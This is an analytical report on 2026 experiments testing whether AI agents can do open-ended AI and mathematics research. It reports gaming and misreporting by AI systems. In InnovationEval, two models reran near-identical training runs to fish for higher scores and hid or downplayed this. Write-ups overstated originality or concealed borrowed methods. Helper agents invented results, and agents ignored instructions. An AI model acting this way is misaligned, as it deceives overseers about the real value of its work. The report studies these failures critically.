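Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The TabPFN question, from the University of Toronto, was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to sound when a change in the data made the model less accurate, but not when the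 change was harmless, and it had to work without access to the right answers.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of model use, separate computing credit and access to the open web. They worked for up to six days, including a one-day extension. They could delegate work to further agents, one of which saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a referee. They could also send drafts to three outside AI review tools.

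The original authors rejected both papers, and gave these scores:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The Personas paper got its best score for originality, so a lack of new ideas was probably not its main problem. Both original research teams found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The Personas agent also produced a minor finding that interested its grader. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely, but the agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect.

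The agents did all the engineering except for fixing a bug in OpenClaw, which needed a human. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and typeset the papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, the TabPFN agent found the fault and fixed it. Nine of the eleven study contributors who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Helper agents invented or misrepresented a result five times, and the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

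**What went wrong.** Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs.

The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and treated the failures as findings. The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, although he had also found in his own experience that the signals the agent tried do not work.

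The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that human graders later found, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave everything similar weight. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

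The agents also didn't go back and start again. The Personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after five hours it settled on the first, which had produced some positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours, and never changed course again, though it had over 100 hours left. It could have handed the question to a new agent with no record of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely did this.

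The agents also used their resources badly. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged rules about how long to explore and then ignored them. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

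### How far the shadow evaluations can be trusted

Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol had the opposite budget problem and used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the best one at a larger scale. It found and used a dataset with a real-world shift, where the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones, but it still made no novel contribution. The study gives no score from the original authors for this run, so the comparison depends on Kirgis and colleagues' judgement.

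Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. All the graders had also co-authored the evaluation, one as a member of its core team, and they knew that an agent had written the papers. They had their own answers to the questions, which could affect their grades. Africa, for example, complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, and mentioned aims that the agent's brief did not include, such as an unsupervised search for traits. He made the complaint in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review.

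Several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team tried to limit the effect of these views by collecting predictions from twelve contributors before the experiments. The median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%, so rejection was expected but not certain. The team also released the reviews, and the logs for the paper that is already public, so that other experts can judge for themselves.

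This kind of bias could get a borderline paper rejected, but it is a less convincing explanation for scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, especially as the agents' own AI reviewers also kept rejecting the papers. The AI reviews are limited evidence, however, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

The set-up may have hurt the agents in other ways. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the two papers were equally poor despite the different number of resets. The Codex run is better evidence because it did not use OpenClaw. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. This may explain why the TabPFN agent wrote up a negative result, but not why it stopped looking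 for a positive one with four days left.

More reasoning did help. In trial runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote so poorly that Kirgis and colleagues did not send the papers to the graders. Using another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the harness was less successful. Fable made sweeping changes based on a single example, much the same mistake the research agents made with their own data.

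### Matching a method the models had not seen

When the task is to improve something measurable, a score can replace the graders. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used this approach in InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the first results, from October 2026.

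The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours of computing, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. Each agent was scored on how much of SDPO's improvement over that existing method it could match. A score of 100% would mean that the agent's method was as good as SDPO, and 0% that it was no better than the existing method.

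On a generous reading, Sol reached 35%. But its method slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared scores after similar training time and counted only the changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this gain by copying methods it already had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

When they could not find a real improvement, both models still submitted better-looking numbers by repeating almost identical training runs and picking out high scores.

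This works because training is partly random. If a change to a method has no effect, but scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the average of many runs will equal the baseline. The best of ten runs, however, will beat it by about 1.5 points on average, and the best of fifty by about 2.2. An agent that reports only the best run can therefore make a useless method look good without falsifying any numbers. Checking the paper's numbers against the logs, as described in the previous section, would not catch this. To find out whether the improvement is real, someone has to run the chosen version again with new random seeds, or give the baseline as many attempts.

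The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved at different points in training). It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and only for some metrics. Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but are not sure how much of it was deliberate.

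Sol behaved better in the shadow evaluation, where it wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The two tests differ in many ways, so the reason is uncertain. A plausible one is that Sol had to raise a score in InnovationEval, whereas in the shadow evaluation it had to write a paper that experts would respect. If so, the measurable targets that make agents easiest to train may also encourage the most cheating.

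Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. They described the mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect. The models' own reasoning showed that the methods were based on earlier work, but the write-ups barely acknowledged it. A reader would have had to rerun the experiments and search the literature to find out that the write-ups contained nothing new.

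Some newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results are useful only for testing how well a model carries out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not name SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that term. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of these models matched SDPO's published score, so a lack of ideas cannot fully explain why they fell short.

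InnovationEval also has limits. It covers only one method, which was published because it worked, while many similar human projects fail and go unpublished. It would be fairer to compare the 15% with what human researchers achieve on the same budget without the paper. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities on frontier AI research, which is why they could not test the company's strongest model. Unless Epoch had an unrestricted version, this restriction may explain some of Fable 5's failure.

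### A society of 936 agents

People chose the question in the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval, but for *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues let agents choose their own hypotheses within a broad theme. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories posted 936 studies to a shared server run by alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and most of their experiments trained or probed small open-weight language models.

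The people in charge provided hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, points out that the laboratories themselves reported how closely they had followed this rule.

**How much was new.** In the clearest comparison, Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 core studies on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) with 166 human papers from leading conferences. About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with only 20% of the agents' studies. Similarly, 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, but only 11% of the agents' studies did. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents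 had built themselves.

This comparison favours the human papers, because a conference had already selected them, while the agents' studies had not been through any selection. Suppose that a conference accepted 32% of submissions, like the one in the first section, and picked the 40 most original of the agents' 125 studies. All 25 studies with something new would be among them, so the share with something new would rise from 20% to about 63%. If the conference selected for working solutions instead, the share with one would rise from 11% to 35%. Even under this very favourable assumption, the agents remain behind, and further behind on working solutions than on new contributions.

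Incentives could explain some of the rest. Conferences prefer new methods, whereas the agents' community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of all the agents' studies supported their main hypothesis. A human community with the same rule might also propose fewer methods. Even so, this would not make the agents' studies more useful for self-improvement, because a laboratory can learn from negative results but still needs methods that work.

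According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, Ahmad and colleagues found that agents without human direction tended to choose similar projects, clustering around small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Maier adds that in controlled trials, showing agents one another's scores made them crowd around an early leader instead of exploring. Chains of citations in the community were no deeper than expected by chance, so there was little sign that agents built on each other's findings over time.

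This fits Salvaggio's point that copies of one model converge on the same ideas. But most of the agents ran on models from one company, so the study cannot show whether a more varied group would also converge. The shadow evaluations give a small hint that it might, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from different companies and both ended up with a negative result on the TabPFN question. Researchers could test this by giving many models the same open questions and counting how often their hypotheses overlap, both within and between model families. Human proposals on the same questions would show how much overlap is normal.

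The topic people give an agent may also influence its ideas more than it seems to. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built a system in which an agent chooses its own question and another model criticises it. In 13 trial runs, the subjects the agent chose changed greatly when the wording of the short description of the research area changed. By trial and error, Fujimura settled on the application of a new technology to a social problem as the research area, and the agent then chose the question.

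### Referees that read and referees that run code

In the final week of the experiment, one laboratory founded a journal whose authors, editors and referees were all agents. The referees wrote 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65, and Maier's account of them shows that such cheap reviews can be worth little.

In one test, referees that read only the text saw 16 drafts with a known flaw and 16 corrected versions. They caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones because the corrections openly described the weakness. Their objections were therefore almost useless to the editor for judging whether a paper was sound. The referees also penalized honesty, since an author who hadn't disclosed the weakness might have done better.

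Testing the referees' criticisms by running code worked better. A guest editor turned 276 of the criticisms into scripts and ran the scripts on the authors' deposited data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. So the criticisms were often worth following up, but nobody could tell which ones without running the test.

The journal's editor, itself an agent, came across the same difference by accident. When the referees ran out of credit and stopped, the editor read the code of three waiting papers. Within 15 minutes it found a serious mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission,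 found that the answers to its benchmark had leaked, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Ahmad and colleagues also compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the texts out of 10 without seeing the authors' names. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for keeping claims in line with evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

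These judges also read only the text. In the same study, all 21 set-ups of text-only AI judges failed a simple test involving text with its words scrambled. Scrambling destroys a paper's argument but keeps its vocabulary, so a judge that follows the argument should detect the damage. If the Gemini judges have the same fault, their scores depend partly on a paper's wording, and the 0.39 is weak evidence that human ideas are more novel.

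The judges' scores do not establish that the agents' ideas are as good as the human ones, because a judge that cannot follow an argument may miss a large difference in novelty as easily as it reports a small one that isn't there. Human authors might score higher because they promote their ideas more boldly, or the real gap might be several times larger than the judges noticed. The agents' lead on rigour is just as doubtful. Agents write careful-sounding prose with many caveats, and the journal has found that such papers can contain fatal errors in the code. The lead also came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones in rigour.

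The same doubt applies to Fujimura's results. All five of the system's final runs produced a complete paper, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level. Reporting every run avoids selecting only the best, but these reviewers also read only the papers.

The continual-learning comparison is stronger evidence on novelty than the scores out of 10, because whether a paper introduces a method or beats the strongest existing one is a more definite question than how novel it is. Anyone can also check the answers, since the full archive is public. Specialists could settle the matter by classifying a random sample of both sets of papers without knowing who wrote them.

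### Too few ideas, or poor judgement about them?

Many of the failures above look like poor judgement. The Personas agent abandoned two of its three methods without properly trying them. Fable 5.1 had the right idea in InnovationEval but dropped it after a few bad results. In the agents' society, 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result treated it as proof that there was no effect, the same mistake the TabPFN agent made. An agent that treats every small negative result as conclusive will discard good ideas along with bad ones.

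Early commitment also harms agents that have useful experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents on series of related research tasks and let them keep code, hypotheses and procedures from earlier tasks. On average, this helped them find stronger solutions sooner. But some agents lost the benefit because they stuck too closely to what had worked before, searched poorly after a good start, or submitted the wrong solution. Under the study's strictest controls, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage.

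Agents may still be short of ideas. In the shadow evaluations, their first hypotheses resembled the experts' own early approaches, so they were sensible but not necessarily original. The experts went on to find better approaches, but the agents did not. On the TabPFN question, Nguyen's experience suggests that the agent was right to drop the signals it did, but it didn't find another idea despite having more than four days to do so. Sol's method in InnovationEval also combined existing methods. Agents have shown some originality by producing new proofs in mathematics, but there a program can check immediately whether an idea works.

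The contributors to the shadow evaluations disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning, and others "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent stops questioning a view it formed early. The logs are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because an agent leaves much the same record whether it has no better idea or refuses to look for one.

An experiment could separate them by changing who supplies the ideas and who decides what to do with them. Researchers would give the same unpublished questions to four groups of agents with equal budgets:

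| | Agent decides when to continue, stop or restart | Expert decides when to continue, stop or restart |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent supplies the ideas** | Ordinary shadow evaluation | Measures the value of better judgement |
| **Expert supplies the ideas** | Measures the value of better ideas | Shows whether the agent can do the rest |

In the right-hand column, the expert could tell an agent to test an idea on more data or return to an earlier one, but could not suggest anything new. If this guidance alone produced good papers, the agents' main weakness would be poor judgement. If good papers appeared only when the expert supplied the idea, the main weakness would be a lack of ideas. If the agents failed even with both kinds of help, the problem would be carrying out the work, as it may have been for the models that knew about SDPO. Specialists who had no part in the experiment and did not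 know which group a paper came from would grade the papers.

As an easier test, researchers could take a random sample of the hypotheses that agents dropped on the first day of a project and test each one with enough data to detect a useful effect. If ten out of thirty worked, the agents would be giving up too early, and a simple rule requiring larger tests might help a good deal. If only one worked, the agents would be right to drop them and would need better ideas. Human researchers probably drop some good ideas too, and running the same test on hypotheses they abandoned would show how many.

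## Do successes on checkable problems carry over to open-ended research?

Agents have done much better in mathematics than in the projects described above. In 2026 they settled open problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, so language models can clearly produce new results. It is less clear how far this helps with building AI, where a program can check only some of the answers.

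### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, some deep and some that nobody had bothered to try. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting unsolved ones for a benchmark. He included a problem only if a human solution would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) reports the first results. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a $300 budget, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a program that checks every step.

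GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra bigger budgets and more attempts, and it solved three more. The runs cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

Astra consistently solved the problems it found easiest, one in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved two others in only one of three attempts each. Another 172 attempts, spread over most of the remaining problems, all failed. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, all 172 would still fail about 18% of the time, so more attempts might eventually succeed. But at roughly $1,000 per attempt, the average here, a hundred attempts at one problem would cost $100,000.

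The benchmark probably understates what Astra can discover, because a model that finds a proof must also translate it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

The score was also soon out of date. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many came from a single OpenAI release.

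### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. OpenAI claimed that the model had fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover about 6% of them. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than running thousands of agents would take. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a wide search can sometimes find without much theory.

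OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. These 17 are about 2% of the release, but that share reflects how little people had checked by then as much as how much was wrong.

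Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, says that 300 of the remaining 719 had a main result with a Lean proof. People need to check the other 419. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

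A correct result may still be of little interest. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. This is one expert's view of one field, but if the same proportion were relevant in other fields, the release would still contain well over a hundred manuscripts that specialists care about.

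OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve, though Sutherland wants it to. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they are very specific or go against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has some of the ability that sceptics say is missing. But a model that poses thousands of questions and keeps those it can answer has an easier task than one that must answer a question somebody needs settled. A full list, including the unsolved problems, would show how often the model's questions were good.

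### What a Lean proof settles

The best-known result is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's agents proved in September that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement accepts as a solution. Astra then took 17 hours to write the Lean proof.

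In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean proof with the written one and found steps where the code proves something different. For example, the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, which makes it a weaker result, and its proof uses a different calculation. The researchers argue that the Lean code therefore does not verify the written proof, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

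A Lean proof can easily pass the checker even though the written proof it was meant to translate is wrong. In a school-level example, Astra was asked for a Lean version of a faulty proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the polynomial incorrectly, as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it, although the original proof was wrong.

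OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. The mismatch between the code and the written proof therefore does little to weaken the evidence that agents can solve hard problems, but it would matter to anyone building on a step in the written proof. It resembles the misattributed numbers in agents' papers, since a real formal proof has been attached to the wrong written argument.

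Lean also cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one people intended, so someone has to read the statement and confirm it. This took about a day for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis was already stated in Lean's mathematical library, where experts had vetted the wording. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved exactly that statement, then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

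| Result | Lean proof | What people have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Lean experts certified the statement and the proof |
| Existence part of the Yang–Mills problem | Yes | Five physicists confirmed that the code addresses the problem; the written proof is unpublished |
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | Yes | The code does not match the written proof |
| 300 of the October manuscripts | Yes | By 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the statements match the original problems |
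| The other 419 manuscripts | No | Mathematicians have checked only some of them |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Not complete | In late November, a numerical certificate that the proof needs was still unreleased |

Understanding a result takes much longer than checking it. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. This is a serious loss for mathematicians, who wanted to know why the result is true more than whether it is. An AI company could often do without an explanation, because it can use a new training method that improves its models before anyone knows why the method works.

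### Who had the idea?

In the most famous cases, people had already found a promising direction. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised the outside force might be the way to make the Navier–Stokes equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement and worked on it with Alpöge, using Anthropic's models. In August they solved the same problem for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction.

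OpenAI started its own attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The rumours were useful because they suggested that the problems were within reach. OpenAI's staff also gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. When another group solved a version of the Euler problem, the staff moved more agents onto Navier–Stokes and showed them the solution. The staff later used Codex to pass the best insights between groups.

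Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, saying that no person or agent on its side had seen their work before its release. But it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

Similar disputes could arise in laboratory science. A company might announce that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a group of biologists might reply that they had already studied the enzyme for years and shared their findings with the model. Even if the result had never been published, it might not be new to the biologists, who had supplied half of it. To settle the dispute, an outsider would need the full conversation to see which claims the researchers typed in and which first appeared in the model's replies. The model's contribution could turn out to be large even if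 the biologists had done most of the early work.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes dispute as a matter of trust, because scientists may stop using AI laboratories' tools on unpublished work. If they did, models would lose a source of good research directions.

OpenAI's model built its Yang–Mills result on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The Yang–Mills problem concerns the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces, and its first part asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He still calls the proof a very important milestone.

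Witten's remark supports Patel's view that great persistence with known ideas can achieve a lot. The second part of the problem, the mass gap, could test this view, because Witten thinks it offers no comparable starting point and is probably far from a solution. If an agent solved it soon, persistence would be a much less convincing explanation for its success.

Alpöge divides the credit for the Riemann proof more evenly. By his account, he chose the approach by steering the work towards a simpler problem he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps and "far outpaced" him. Choosing the approach may have taken a small part of the time, but without it Claude might have spent its effort on something hopeless. Nobody has reported running the same model without his guidance, which would test this.

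Even with this kind of help, the agents' part isn't routine, because experts knew about Balaban's programme for decades without finishing it. If agents depend on such help, the supply of promising directions could limit the pace of self-improvement. But if AI research also contains many good ideas that people abandoned because they were too laborious, agents could make progress for years by finishing them.

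### Searching for a higher score

AI research has no equivalent of Lean, but agents can use scores to check their work. In a metric-driven search, an agent starts with a working program, such as one that trains a small language model. It proposes a change, runs the new version and measures the result. If the score improves, it keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

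Scores vary by chance, so the agent needs a rule for what counts as an improvement. Suppose it keeps a change only if the gain is more than two standard deviations above the average gain from chance alone. A useless change then passes about 2.3% of the time, so a thousand useless changes produce about 23 false improvements. Rerunning those 23 with new random seeds, under the same rule, leaves about 0.5 on average. The second round adds only 23 runs to the original thousand, so checking takes little compute here compared with the search.

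*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) improved on this loop by using a team of agents that share a record of what has worked and failed, form groups around promising hypotheses, and criticise one another's proposals before using any computing power on them. On a language-model training task, the team reached a target score 1.9 times faster than Autoresearch, a single-agent system. When both started from an already strong version, the team found seven more improvements and Autoresearch found none.

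Gao and colleagues also tested whether one gain held up on other datasets. The agents had found a better way to predict how changes to a protein affect its binding, and it beat the best existing model by 12.5% on the dataset they were working on. The same method, unmodified, beat the previous best by 6.5% across all 217 datasets in the collection. A smaller gain is to be expected, because the agents had picked the method for its success on one dataset. That the gain was still about half as large is good evidence that the method is a real improvement.

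In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported on Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, AI agents that worked on ten target failures. They compared the agents with 28 human researchers, but Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, so it cannot show whether agents are better or worse than people at this work. The design replaces the vague aim of making a model safe, which has no score, with reducing named failures, which can be scored. Choosing those failures is an important research decision, made before work on reducing them begins.

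### A claimed saving of 30%

In the most ambitious of these projects, a human governor gave some ten thousand research agents the single, much broader goal of improving the pretraining of language models (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026, *A Society of Researchers*). Agents acting as principal investigators wrote proposals, three AI judges scored them, and the best received computing power. The governor set the budgets and wrote the calls for proposals, but assigned no tasks.

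After reading the literature, the agents chose a known idea called growth, which means building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One of the society's laboratories measured a small gain. Another noticed that the conclusion depended on whether the computing power used to train the small model was counted. A third rebuilt the whole pipeline, included that computation, and reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computing power.

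If that figure is right and holds for large models, it is a valuable result. Using 30% less computing power makes training about 1.4 times as efficient, which equals about four months of progress at the recent pace of roughly tripling each year.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since it was nearly a hundred times the spread among three runs of the ordinary method. But several of the laboratories tested the claim and did not all get the same answer, and no outside researcher had reviewed any of the papers. The third laboratory also prepared its own training data, and its baseline differed greatly from the earlier one, so the two gains are hard to compare. The governor has opened another call to settle the disagreement.

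The agents did not invent growth, but they worked out for themselves that the accounting mattered and designed an experiment to deal with it. They showed better judgement than the agents in the shadow evaluations. Asaria and colleagues plan, but have not yet run, a trial in which other agents work on the same goal with the same amount of computing but without the society's rules. The trial would show whether the organisation was responsible for the agents' success.

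### Can a score stand in for judgement?

Those who expect the successes to carry over can point out that much of AI development already has numerical measures of progress. Engineers measure how much computing power a model needs to reach a given test loss, how fast it answers and how many programming tasks it completes. Small gains also multiply. Twenty independent improvements of 5% each make a system about 2.7 times as efficient, even if none of them is a great idea.

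This argument leaves out the judgment needed to apply a measurement, as the growth experiments show. Suppose that training a large model from scratch takes 100 units of computing power, while growing it from a small model takes 60, plus 20 to train the small model. Growth saves 40% if the laboratory already has the small model, 20% if it must train one, and 35% if it trains one and uses it to grow four large models. Someone has to know which of these figures applies to the laboratory. Saving computing power is among the easiest goals in AI research to measure, and deciding what would count as a more helpful assistant is far harder.

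Even so, a hard choice need not take long. A researcher who spends a week choosing a good measure may keep a thousand agents busy for months, and the human share of the time limits the speed-up. This limit becomes serious if measures soon need replacing. When agents find ways to raise a score without improving the model, people have to design a new measure, and in InnovationEval both of the main models tested inflated their scores by repeating runs. Laboratories could usefully record how long a typical measure lasts before researchers have to replace it.

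An improvement found on a small model may shrink or disappear on a large one, whereas a proof stays true. Suppose a change saves 30% of the computing power needed to train a small model, and the saving halves each time training uses ten times more computing power. At 10,000 times the computing power, the change would save less than 2%. A search that tests changes only on the small model would rank this one above a change that saves 10% at every size.

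Laboratories can guard against this by testing in stages. Suppose a test takes one unit of compute on a small model, and 10 and 100 units on two larger ones. An agent could try 1,000 changes on the small model, the best 50 on the next and the best 5 on the largest, using 2,000 units in total. Testing all 1,000 on the largest would take 100,000. The staged search shows whether a gain is fading, but its first stage discards any change that helps only large models. Even the largest test model is also much smaller than a frontier model, so someone must still judge which results to trust with a full training run. An explanation of why a method works could help them predict where it stops working.

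GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems under the fixed budget, but none of its 15 papers on the scientists' open problems met their standard. The difference in success rates means little, since a model with a 3% chance on each of 15 problems would fail them all about 63% of the time. But Bloom had picked problems that experts had failed to solve, while the scientists had proposed follow-up studies they considered feasible. Astra's failure on the apparently easier work suggests that its mathematical ability does not carry over fully.

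The tests of open-ended research described earlier did not include OpenAI's unreleased model, which is more capable than Astra. Marcus writes in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the model could be a real step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and machine-made training data, "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI has disclosed too little about its methods for outsiders to tell. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* similarly suggests that the Riemann proof might foreshadow faster AI progress or might reflect a skill limited to mathematics and coding.

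Running a set of shadow evaluations on the new models would help to decide between these possibilities. A laboratory could also use its own history to estimate how much skill at checkable problems is worth. It would list the changes that made its latest model better than the one before, then check whether testing each change on a small model, with a measure fixed in advance, would have shown that it was useful. If the changes that pass account for most of the improvement, agents that are good only at checkable problems could already do most of the work of improving models. If most of the improvement came from changes that looked useless or unmeasurable at the time, success in mathematics would be weak evidence of how soon agents can build their successors.

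## Can the checking of research be automated?

Most AI research has no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to read a paper, and often its code and logs, before a laboratory can safely build on it. If agents write papers faster than people can check them, more papers will not necessarily lead to more progress, because the laboratory must either ignore most of them or risk building on false results.

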